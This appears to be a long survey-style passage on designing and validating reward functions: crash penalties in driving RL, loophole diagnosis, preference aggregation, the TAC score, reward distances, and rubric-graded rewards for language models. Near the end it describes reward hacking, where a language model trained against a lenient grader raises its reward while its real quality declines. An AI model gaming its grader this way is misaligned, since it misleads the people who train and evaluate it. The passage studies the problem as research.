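More recent reward functions can look just as lenient. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. If a parked car earns 0, driving scores higher on those two terms even if the car crashes on almost two drives in three. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By the same comparison, driving scores at least as high as staying parked if the car hits a vehicle on up to five drives in seven, or a pedestrian on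 up to five in eight. Both rewards also have terms that apply at every step, which could move these figures in either direction, and a separate safety constraint could make an agent more careful than its reward requires. Still, the crash penalties are far too small relative to the arrival rewards to reflect the caution that people expect of a driver.

### Telling a loophole from a failure to learn

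Researchers still often judge driving rewards by training agents and counting collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compares several rewards this way. In the densest traffic tested, the agent trained on the best reward had a collision rate of 38.8%, against about 62% for agents trained on two simpler versions. A collision rate doesn't show whether crashes come from a flawed reward or from incomplete learning.

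To tell whether misbehaviour comes from the reward function or from a failure to learn, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory in which the agent misbehaves, changing it as little as possible to remove the misbehaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If the edited version does, the agent has probably failed to learn what the reward favours.

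For example, suppose an agent trained on Isele and colleagues' reward finds a lorry blocking the road and drives into it. The reward subtracts 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for arriving. In the edited trajectory, the car waits for the lorry to move and then completes its trip. If the lorry leaves after one minute, waiting subtracts 3 points and the edited trajectory has a return of about −2. This is better than −10, so the agent crashed because it failed to learn the better behaviour. If the lorry leaves after five minutes, waiting subtracts 15 points and the return is about −14. The crash now has the higher return, so the fault is in the reward.

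Under the published rules, episodes last at most 60 seconds, so waiting loses at most 3 points and the loophole doesn't arise. It would arise if someone reused the reward without the time limit. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem for progress rewards in general, where a car may ram an obstacle because a long wait loses more points than a collision.

Comparing two trajectories can mislead when luck affects the outcome, as when a car runs a red light without consequence. In such cases, designers should compare the average returns over many runs of each behaviour.

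Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers working by trial and error notice the worst ones and remove them before publication, so we can't infer much from these papers about how often loopholes arise. Subtler loopholes are easier to miss because an agent can exploit them while still driving fairly well.

Developers of language models have begun to automate the search for exploits in training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using agents to look for them before training starts, then auditing the model's behaviour during training.

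### When people disagree

The preference-order check depends on people agreeing about which behavior is better, and few comparisons are as easy as one between a crash and a car that stays parked. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to compare pairs of driving agents that were supposed to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The judges agreed with one another only about 79% of the time. A reward function that ranks a fifth of such pairs differently from one judge may therefore be doing no worse than another judge would.

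Knox and colleagues let the correct ranking come either from one person or from a process that combines many people's views, such as regulation. Majority voting is an obvious candidate for such a process, but it can produce rankings that no reward function can match. Suppose three people rank a fast drive, a smooth drive and a quiet drive:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Fast | Smooth | Quiet |
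| Cyclist | Smooth | Quiet | Fast |
| Resident | Quiet | Fast | Smooth |

Two of the three prefer fast to smooth, two prefer smooth to quiet, and two prefer quiet to fast. This cycle is Condorcet's voting paradox. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, because the fast drive would need a higher return than the smooth one, the smooth one a higher return than the quiet one, and the quiet one a higher return than the fast one.

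Combining people's attitudes to risk is also difficult, because the result depends on what the designer averages. Suppose a successful drive is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0. One person tolerates up to one crash in 100,000 drives, and another tolerates up to one in a million. Averaging the two probabilities gives one crash in about 182,000 drives. Averaging the crash returns, which are about −1 million and −10 million, gives one in about 550,000. Both methods give the two people equal weight, but the first allows about three times as many crashes.

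Driving cultures differ between regions, and the people affected differ from car to car. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest writing several reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. They also discuss multi-objective RL, which trains a set of policies so that the weights can be chosen later. This can help when fuel prices change, for example, but someone must still choose weights before the car drives, and that choice needs the same checks. Shi and Knox leave every comparison to a single decision-maker, so a group that uses their method has to resolve its disagreements first.

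A designer can at least run the checks separately for each group and publish the results. If a reward function meets the passengers' limit on risk but not the cyclists', both groups can then see that the designer overrode the cyclists' preference.

### Attitudes to risk that an expected sum cannot hold

The indifference-point check works only if the person has an indifference point, and someone who accepts no added risk of death for any gain doesn't have one. Other people's indifference points change with the question. Suppose a passenger would accept a ten-minute delay to cut the risk of a crash from 1 in 100,000 to zero, but not to cut it from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Many people value certainty this way. An expected return gives both reductions the same value, 1/100,000 of the loss from a crash, so no crash penalty can reproduce both choices.

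The designer can check whether this matters by asking about several levels of risk and seeing whether one crash penalty fits all the answers. If none does, the designer can ask the passenger to reconsider, since some people would change their minds once they saw that the two reductions prevent the same number of crashes. Others would stand by their answers, in which case the reward can't fully represent what they want.

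Another approach is to rank the objectives so that safety always comes before progress. A strict ranking would keep the car parked, because moving at all creates some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving agent with four ranked goals that avoids this problem by giving each goal a threshold, which people have to tune by hand. A safety threshold serves much the same purpose as an indifference point, so the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

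### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues object that people have to carry out the eight checks by hand. They argue that nobody can manually verify whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, so they call for automatic validation. As a first step, they suggest programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios.

The objection applies strongly to loopholes, because people can only compare trajectories they think of. It applies less to the crash and parked-car tests, which need only three returns and still revealed a fault in every reward Knox and colleagues could test. But passing a few hand-picked tests doesn't show that a reward is safe.

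#### Searching every state of a model

In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) responds to this call with model checking, in which software explores every state that a formal model can reach. Gu writes the reward as an automaton similar to a reward machine, with separate running totals for safety, comfort and progress. A designer can then use the software to check, for example, that the weighted sum of the three totals is zero or less whenever the car is dangerously close to an obstacle. If this claim is false, the software can return a counterexample.

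Gu's example automaton appears to fail this test. During normal driving, each total rises by 1 per unit of time. After ten units, all three totals equal 10, so their weighted sum is positive when the car gets too close.

The automaton also divides the safety total by a large number, such as 100, when the car collides. This penalizes the collision only if the total is positive. If time spent too close to an obstacle has already reduced the total to −50, a collision changes it to −0.5, which improves the score. Checking the preference order of a collision and a near miss would reveal this error.

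Exhaustive search quickly becomes slow as the problem grows. With an earlier version of the tool, the time needed to compute safe driving strategies grew exponentially with the maximum driving time. The experiments in the 2024 paper cover a single left turn at an intersection. The results also apply only to the model, which may leave out things that happen on a real road.

#### Comparing successful and failed runs

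Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, automate the preference-order check for robot-arm tasks. A language model writes a reward function, and an agent trains on it. When the model revises the reward, a program scores stored trajectories with the new version and checks whether the successful ones score higher than the failed ones. If enough of them do, the agent trains on the new version. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and revises the reward again, which avoids a training run on a reward that failed the check. On 10 of 12 tasks, agents trained on the resulting rewards did at least as well as agents trained on expert-written rewards.

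The check compares average reward per step, however, while the agent maximises the total. Sun and colleagues use the average because failed runs are often longer and can collect more reward simply by lasting longer. But an agent can exploit exactly this, as the gridworld shows:

| Reward per step | Straight to the goal: average (total) | Ten steps forward and back: average (total) |
|---|---|---|
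| +1 for a step towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 1 (4) | 0.5 (5) |
| −1 until the goal | −1 (−4) | −1 (−10) |

The first reward passes the check even though the policy that maximizes it never arrives. The second is aligned but fails, because the check requires the successful run to score higher and the averages are equal. Comparing totals would give the right answer in both cases.

#### Screening rewards before training

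Ma and colleagues screen rewards for racing agents in a similar way. In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions. A program keeps the five that agree best with the comparisons collected so far, and an agent trains on each. A second model, which can process video, then compares the five agents and adds ten comparisons. This model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another.

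Ma and colleagues also tested whether the screening could predict which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. It did clearly better than guessing only with about 100 or more comparisons, but the racing experiments collected at most 40 each. They conclude that the screening probably contributed little to their results. The screening may need even more than 100 comparisons, because those it used were also part of the set used to measure its accuracy.

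Both systems compare average rewards. Ma and colleagues have a better reason to, since their races are long enough to resemble a task that never ends. With only a few dozen comparisons, it seems safer to discard reward functions that get an obvious case wrong than to rank the rest by small differences in agreement.

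## Measuring how far a reward function agrees with people

A pass-or-fail check can rule out a reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car, but it is less useful for deciding which of two imperfect reward functions is closer to what people want. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a person's comparisons to score how closely a reward function matches that person's preferences.

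### How the score works

A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which of the two is better, or that they are equally good. The designer then calculates the return of each trajectory and counts how often the two rankings agree:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The formula is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. A score of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

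Suppose a person compares ten pairs. The reward function agrees on eight, disagrees on one, and gives equal returns to both members of the last. The score is (8 − 1)/√(10 × 9) = 7/√90, or about 0.74. The score would be 0.8 if the reward function had ranked the last pair correctly, and 0.6 if it had ranked that pair wrongly.

The comparisons can include policies with uncertain outcomes, such as the earlier one that crashes on one drive in ten. Muslimani and colleagues imagine a person who ranks success first, then staying parked, then this policy, then a guaranteed crash. A reward function with returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash orders five of the six pairs as the person does but ranks the risky policy above staying parked, so its TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

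The person can skip some pairs, but the score assumes that their answers don't run in a circle.

### When shaping and rescaling leave it unchanged

TAC depends only on the order of the returns, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks without an end, potential-based shaping never changes the score if and only if both sides of every comparison have the same distribution of start states.

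The gridworld shows why the start matters. With a reward of −1 per step, walking straight to the goal has a return of −4 from four cells away and −8 from eight cells away. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, shaping adds 4 to the first return and 8 to the second, so both become 0. The original reward function agrees with a person who prefers the shorter trip, but the two trips tie under the shaped one.

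Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless in a task that never ends, but not when episodes differ in length. Potential-based shaping can change the score if recordings stop early, because the return then includes the potential of the last state. After 200 steps at γ = 0.99, that potential has a weight of 0.13.

### How many comparisons it takes

Nobody can rank every trajectory, so the score has to come from a sample. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ in kind. For the Hungry Thirsty task, they took four poor, four middling and four good runs from partly trained agents. They then calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions from samples of various sizes and compared each sample's ranking of the functions with the ranking from a set of 1,200 trajectories. Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25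 and 0.98 for 100. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that 12 trajectories, or 66 pairs, put two reward functions in the same order as the 1,200 did about nine times in ten.

That result is encouraging about noise, but it doesn't cover behaviour that partly trained agents never show, because the large set came from the same kind of agent as the small ones.

It is harder to establish whether a higher TAC leads to a better agent. In the Gran Turismo test, Ma and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from 400 comparisons. TAC predicted the preferred agent clearly better than chance only when the sample had about 100 comparisons or more.

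The full system collected far fewer comparisons per run but still worked well. All ten runs produced agents that stayed within the limits for hitting other cars and leaving the track, and three of the ten finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time. A simpler system that wrote one reward function per round beat GT Sophy in one run of ten.

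Small samples give imprecise estimates of TAC. If a reward function agrees with a person on 80% of all pairs, its true TAC is 0.6. The standard error of an estimate is about 0.16 with 25 independent comparisons and about 0.08 with 100. Scoring rival reward functions on the same comparisons removes some of the noise, but a gap of 0.05 between their scores will often be due to chance.

### Choosing between two reward functions

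Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven RL practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each person did this four times with the reward functions alone, four times with TAC added, and four times with TAC and a plot of where the rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward function spent more time not hungry.

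| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With TAC and a plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Muslimani and colleagues report that the success rate rose by 41% and workload fell 1.5-fold when participants had the score, and 82% of participants preferred having it. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include ranking the trajectories.

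Without the score, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing. The choices should have been easy, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the better reward function finished training with 30 to 52 hunger-free steps per episode, compared with one or two for the worse one.

However, the help participants got was unusually reliable, because the "expert" ranking came from the same true score that determined which choices were correct. A real expert makes mistakes and may care about things that no score measures. The study therefore shows that people can use a good summary of the right answer, but it doesn't show how good a summary based on human judgement would be. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 11 participants.

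### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task and used real human judgements. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, tuned a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft on a pad. They set eight weights, for distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashes and safe landings. One author had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants could watch 15 of the pairs.

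After every adjustment, all participants saw the return of both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the TAC. The other five could have counted the agreements themselves, so the study isolates the value of having the count as a single number.

Agents trained on the final reward functions reached the pad in 63% of test landings when participants had the score and 20% when they didn't. Participants with the score reported a workload about 30% lower, but they made only slightly fewer adjustments, 44 on average against 50 in the other group.

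The averages hide a lot of variation. The table lists every participant's final reward function, from the lowest TAC to the highest.

| Saw the TAC | Final TAC | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.24 | 0% |
| No | 0.41 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| No | 0.61 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
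| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |

Four of the five people without the score failed completely, and the fifth succeeded almost every time. If one more person had done as well as the fifth, the group's average would have doubled to about 40%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but it is based on very few people.

All three reward functions in the table with a TAC below 0.5 contained a gross error: one rewarded crashing, and two rewarded moving away from the pad. This suggests that a low TAC can expose such errors without training an agent. Scores between 0.6 and 0.75 are much less informative, since a reward function with a TAC of 0.62 led to perfect landings and one with 0.68 led to none.

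Part of the scatter arises because some reward functions are harder for an agent to learn from. The participant with a TAC of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. The expert's choices mostly fit that objective, but an agent gets no reward to learn from until it happens to land safely.

### Training a reward model on the score

After seeing how much work the tuning took, Muslimani and colleagues handed it to a program. Such programs usually change the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction improves the score. TAC gives them no direction, because a tiny change in the weights rarely reverses the order of any pair. Their alternative, Soft-TAC, replaces the sudden jump with a smooth curve:

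Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

Here y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory A and −1 if they prefer B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. If α = 1 and the person prefers A, the pair contributes 0.10 when A's return is 0.1 higher than B's, 0.76 when it is 1 higher, and 0.995 when it is 3 higher. If A's return is 3 lower than B's, the pair contributes −0.995.

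As α grows, every contribution approaches 1 or −1 and Soft-TAC approaches TAC, as long as nothing ties. (In the ten-pair example it approaches 0.7 instead of 0.74, because the tied pair counts as 0.)

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the best Soft-TAC are exactly those that fit every answer, provided that the person makes no mistakes and the model can represent at least one such function. They also prove that mistakes don't change which reward function is best, even if some pairs are more error-prone than others, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The second proof concerns the whole population of possible comparisons, not a finite sample. Both proofs apply in the limit as α goes to infinity, whereas the experiments used α = 1.

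In practice, Soft-TAC differs from the usual method, which fits the Bradley-Terry model with a cross-entropy loss, in how it treats pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way by 3 points, that pair affects the weight updates almost 100 times as strongly under cross-entropy as under Soft-TAC, so Soft-TAC nearly ignores it. This helps if the person clicked the wrong button, but it is dangerous if the pair is the only one that shows a rare and serious fault, because training treats both cases the same way.

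The table compares agents trained on the two kinds of learned reward and on each task's existing reward function. Reacher and Hopper are simulated robots.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Existing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher: final return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper: final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
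| Gran Turismo, fast style: lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Gran Turismo, timid style: collisions | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Gran Turismo, aggressive style: collisions | 24 | 19 | 9 |

In the first three tasks, Soft-TAC and cross-entropy did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and both methods performed much worse than the existing reward. Soft-TAC's clearest advantage was in fast driving, where the program learned a single weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set this weight at about 7, and cross-entropy set it at about 0.5.

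Yet the two fast-driving rewards had almost the same TAC, at 0.97 and 0.965. They ranked nearly every pair alike but produced agents whose lap times differed by seven seconds. The timid rewards had a TAC of about −0.27 under Soft-TAC, so they contradicted roughly 63% of the comparisons, but the agents still drove timidly. The guarantees require that some available reward function fit the comparisons. Probably none did, because the program could adjust only the weights for overtaking and collisions.

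Lunar Lander's own reward function had a TAC of only 0.62 yet led to perfect landings, while the ten Soft-TAC rewards scored between 0.81 and 0.88 but led to fewer. TAC may still be measuring agreement with the expert correctly, because the test counted only whether a leg touched the pad, while the expert also preferred quick landings and preferred a quick crash to long hovering before a crash.

### Distance from a known reward function

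When a trusted reward function already exists, for example in a benchmark, designers can compare a new one with it directly. But subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't measure how far the two agree. In the gridworld, changing the reward per step from −1 to −100 leaves the ranking of trajectories the same, while changing it from −0.01 to +0.01 reverses the ranking.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solved this with a distance called EPIC. It first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

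C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for leaving s, it also subtracts Φ(s) from R(s, A, S′). The formula subtracts R(s, A, S′), so the two Φ(s) terms cancel. The other potentials cancel in a similar way. The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

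Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the *regret*, meaning the true return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two best policies make. The limit holds even in untested environments, but it can be very loose. With ten states, four actions and transitions drawn uniformly, K can be as high as 400. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, regret can never exceed 200, and with K at 400 the limit is lower than that only when the distance is below about 0.0003. Gleave and colleagues also found in experiments that EPIC predicts the performance of trained policies, which is more useful in practice than the guarantee.

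EPIC's random draws include physically impossible moves, such as a car jumping across town. A learned reward function was never trained on such moves, so it may give them arbitrary values. DARD, the distance introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), avoids much of this problem by using the environment's actual transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem of having sampled only a few transitions.

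Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC and DARD can both assign a nonzero distance to equivalent reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for an action and another gives 0 or 2 depending on a fair coin toss. Their expected returns are identical, but EPIC and DARD can still treat them as different. STARC ignores this difference, as well as differences in shaping and scale. A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one means that some policy change could look like an improvement under one reward function but do real harm under the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that this makes STARC the right measure, since any other distance with both properties must be equivalent to it. However, STARC depends on how the environment behaves, so a result for one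 city's roads need not hold for another's.

All three distances need a true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. Closeness to a good reward function also isn't always the right aim. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.18) between how closely a generated reward function matched GT Sophy's and where its agent finished.

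TAC can also test one reward function against another if a known reward function is used in place of a person to answer the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluated EARS this way. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also reports TAC scores of this kind, between 0.60 and 0.72 for its own method on three simulated robots. Both uses compare one formula with another, so they add no evidence about agreement with people.

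### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest yes-or-no test of whether a robot is aligned with a human. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, and nearly aligned if its expected return under that function, from any state, is at most a small amount ε below the optimum. The test has to catch misaligned robots without learning their whole reward function.

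The passenger in the earlier example counts a crash as 300,000 minutes of delay. Suppose the only decision is whether to take a back road that adds 10 minutes and cuts the risk of a crash by 1 in 10,000. The passenger would take it, and so would any robot that counts a crash as more than 100,000 minutes. Asking whether the robot would take the back road is therefore enough to tell whether it is aligned in this case, even though the weight it gives a crash may be far from the passenger's.

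With more decisions, each best action restricts the robot's weights to one side of a boundary, as people's answers did when designers fitted weights. The test checks only the boundaries that matter. The robot's weights must be strictly inside them, which rules out a robot whose weights are all zero, since it is indifferent to everything and might behave perfectly by luck.

The proof assumes that the robot maximises some reward function, that this function is a weighted sum of the same terms as the human's, and that the robot correctly answers questions about its rewards, values or preferences. If testers can only watch the robot act, they can't establish exact alignment. Brown and colleagues also show that two carefully built test environments can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

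Passing the test in one ordinary environment is weaker evidence. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B. This agent would pass the test wherever A is available, but its TAC over the three outcomes is only 0.33.

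### High scores that hide serious faults

TAC covers more of the ranking than a test of the best policy does, but only for the trajectories chosen for the test. Skalse and colleagues explain that any test on a fixed set is unsatisfactory because optimising a reward function moves the agent away from the data people used to check that function.

A reward function can have a high TAC and still rank the worst trajectory first, as the boat race shows. Suppose a designer records 20 ordinary races, and the game's points rank all 190 pairs as a person would. The TAC is 1. The designer then adds the run in which the boat circles the lagoon, which earns the most points but which the person ranks last. The reward function gets all 20 new pairs wrong, but the TAC falls only to (190 − 20)/210, or 0.81, as high as the best result in the Lunar Lander study. A strong optimiser will still choose the lagoon,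 because it selects the trajectory with the most points.

TAC also gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake. The driving reward with returns of 10, 0 and −50 has a TAC of 0.67 because it ranks crashing on one drive in ten above staying parked. A reward function with returns of 10 for success, 11 for staying parked and −200 for a crash also scores 0.67, but its only fault is that it ranks staying parked above a successful drive, so the car never drives. Most people would consider the first fault far worse.

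A reward function can have a perfect TAC and still rank dangerous policies too high. If the crash return in the first example drops from −50 to −100, the policy that crashes on one drive in ten falls below staying parked, and the TAC rises to 1. But the reward function still ranks driving above staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below 1 in 11. Designers can expose this problem by including gambles with a crash risk close to what people accept, such as one crash in 50,000 drives.

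To look for exploits, designers can train an agent on the candidate reward function, add its highest-scoring runs to the comparisons and recalculate TAC. This requires some of the training that TAC otherwise avoids, but it tests the part of the ranking that an optimiser will reach. It also makes sense to keep a short list of comparisons that a reward function must get right, whatever its overall score, and to publish every pair on which it disagrees with the person. In the 2025 study, 73% of participants liked the version with the plot best, and one said it showed exactly which trajectories the reward function had misranked.

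## Tests, graders and rubrics as rewards for language models

The same framework covers language models. The prompt is the start state, each word or part of a word the model writes is an action, and the finished answer is the trajectory. Developers usually give a single reward once the answer is complete, so discounting hardly matters. The hard part is setting that reward, because no formula measures whether medical advice, for example, is good.

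For some tasks a program can check the answer, such as by comparing it with a known result or running automatic tests on code. For others, a second language model, the grader, scores the answer. The grader can give an overall score from 1 to 10, or it can work through a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria in plain language. A rubric is much like the weighted sums in driving rewards, except that it uses written criteria instead of measurements. Developers also use reward models fitted to people's comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.

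### From criteria to score to update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. A language model turned that answer into seven criteria. In training, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. The table applies these weights to two invented answers.

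| Criterion | Weight | Detailed answer, full dose | Short answer, safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Half met, counted as met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
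| Interprets the main blood result | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Score (weight met ÷ 5.3) | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The detailed answer, which recommends five times the safe dose, scores slightly higher. A strict grader would reverse the order by withholding the 0.7 points for the fourth criterion, which also requires the answer to note the lower dose. The detailed answer would then score 0.38. The designer could also give the safe-dose criterion a much larger weight.

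To train the model, Gunjal and colleagues had it write 16 answers to each prompt, scored them all, and updated it with an algorithm called GRPO. For each answer, GRPO computes

advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

If the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the two answers have advantages of 1.1 and 0.9. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so both of these answers would become more likely. A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that all 16 fail, does not affect their ranking, whatever its weight.

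Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its starting point, so the rubric is only part of the objective the model is trained to maximise.

### Whether readable criteria help

Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on a grader's overall ratings scored 23.9%, while one trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training on rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well, at 35.9%. When the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%.

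These gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini was the grader both in training and in the main evaluations. Showing the grader the rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10 gave better results overall than adding up the weights, though only the weights show how much one criterion counts against another. In a separate test, removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional left the result about the same (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), so the labels may have had little influence on training.

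According to *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a checkable criterion should have an explicit condition for passing, make sense without other documents or criteria, and test only one thing. The fourth criterion in the table, however, tests more than one thing.

Their program also removes many misleading criteria without human labels. It collects answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and drops any criterion that the weaker model passes more often by over 10 percentage points. This assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect. If stronger models tend to pad their answers, the program could delete a criterion that rewards brevity.

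### How closely graders agree with experts

A clear rubric can still produce bad rewards if the grader misapplies it. Researchers check for this by having people grade the same answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used medical and science experts. *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) used physicians. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to judge how well answers followed instructions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) recruited machine learning researchers to judge research plans. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the authors graded the answers themselves.

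In the table, F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the grader's false alarms and misses. Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Source | Judgements | Grader and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical: GPT-4o-mini | 3,220 | F1 0.76 | |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical: GPT-OSS-120B | 3,220 | F1 0.80 | |
| *MeditronFO*: Gemma-4-31B | 29,511 | F1 0.70 | F1 0.67 |
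| He and colleagues: grader before and after training on expert labels | Held-out set | F1 0.52, then 0.73 | |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | 664 | κ 0.76 (89% agree) | |
| Goel and colleagues: majority of three models | Plans for 100 goals | κ 0.30 | |
| *JHealthBench-L* | 911 | | κ 0.51 (76% agree) |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the graders. They show that physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion, and that a grader can match a physician about as well as another physician does. Closer agreement may therefore require clearer criteria as well as better graders.

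Simple criteria are easier to apply. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) found that language models agreed strongly with experts when grading students' answers yes or no, but agreed less as the rubrics allowed more levels of credit. In *iRULER* (2026), a grader with a rubric agreed with two writing tutors more closely than a grader without one did (0.88 against 0.76, where 1 is the maximum).

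#### Why ordinary agreement is not enough

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders whose F1 scores, measured against medical experts, differed by only four points. The graders differed much more when used as sources of reward. The team trained the same model against each grader. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited, and the team counted those that all three rejected.

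With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, the share of new medical credits that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader improved from 0.21 to 0.29 on HealthBench, then fell to 0.28 while its training reward kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure.

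The agreement figures hide this partly because they count both kinds of error together. The model loses some useful training when a grader wrongly rejects a good answer, but when the grader wrongly accepts a bad one, the model can learn to repeat whatever got it accepted. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, according to a majority of the three checkers. A validation report should therefore give the two rates separately.

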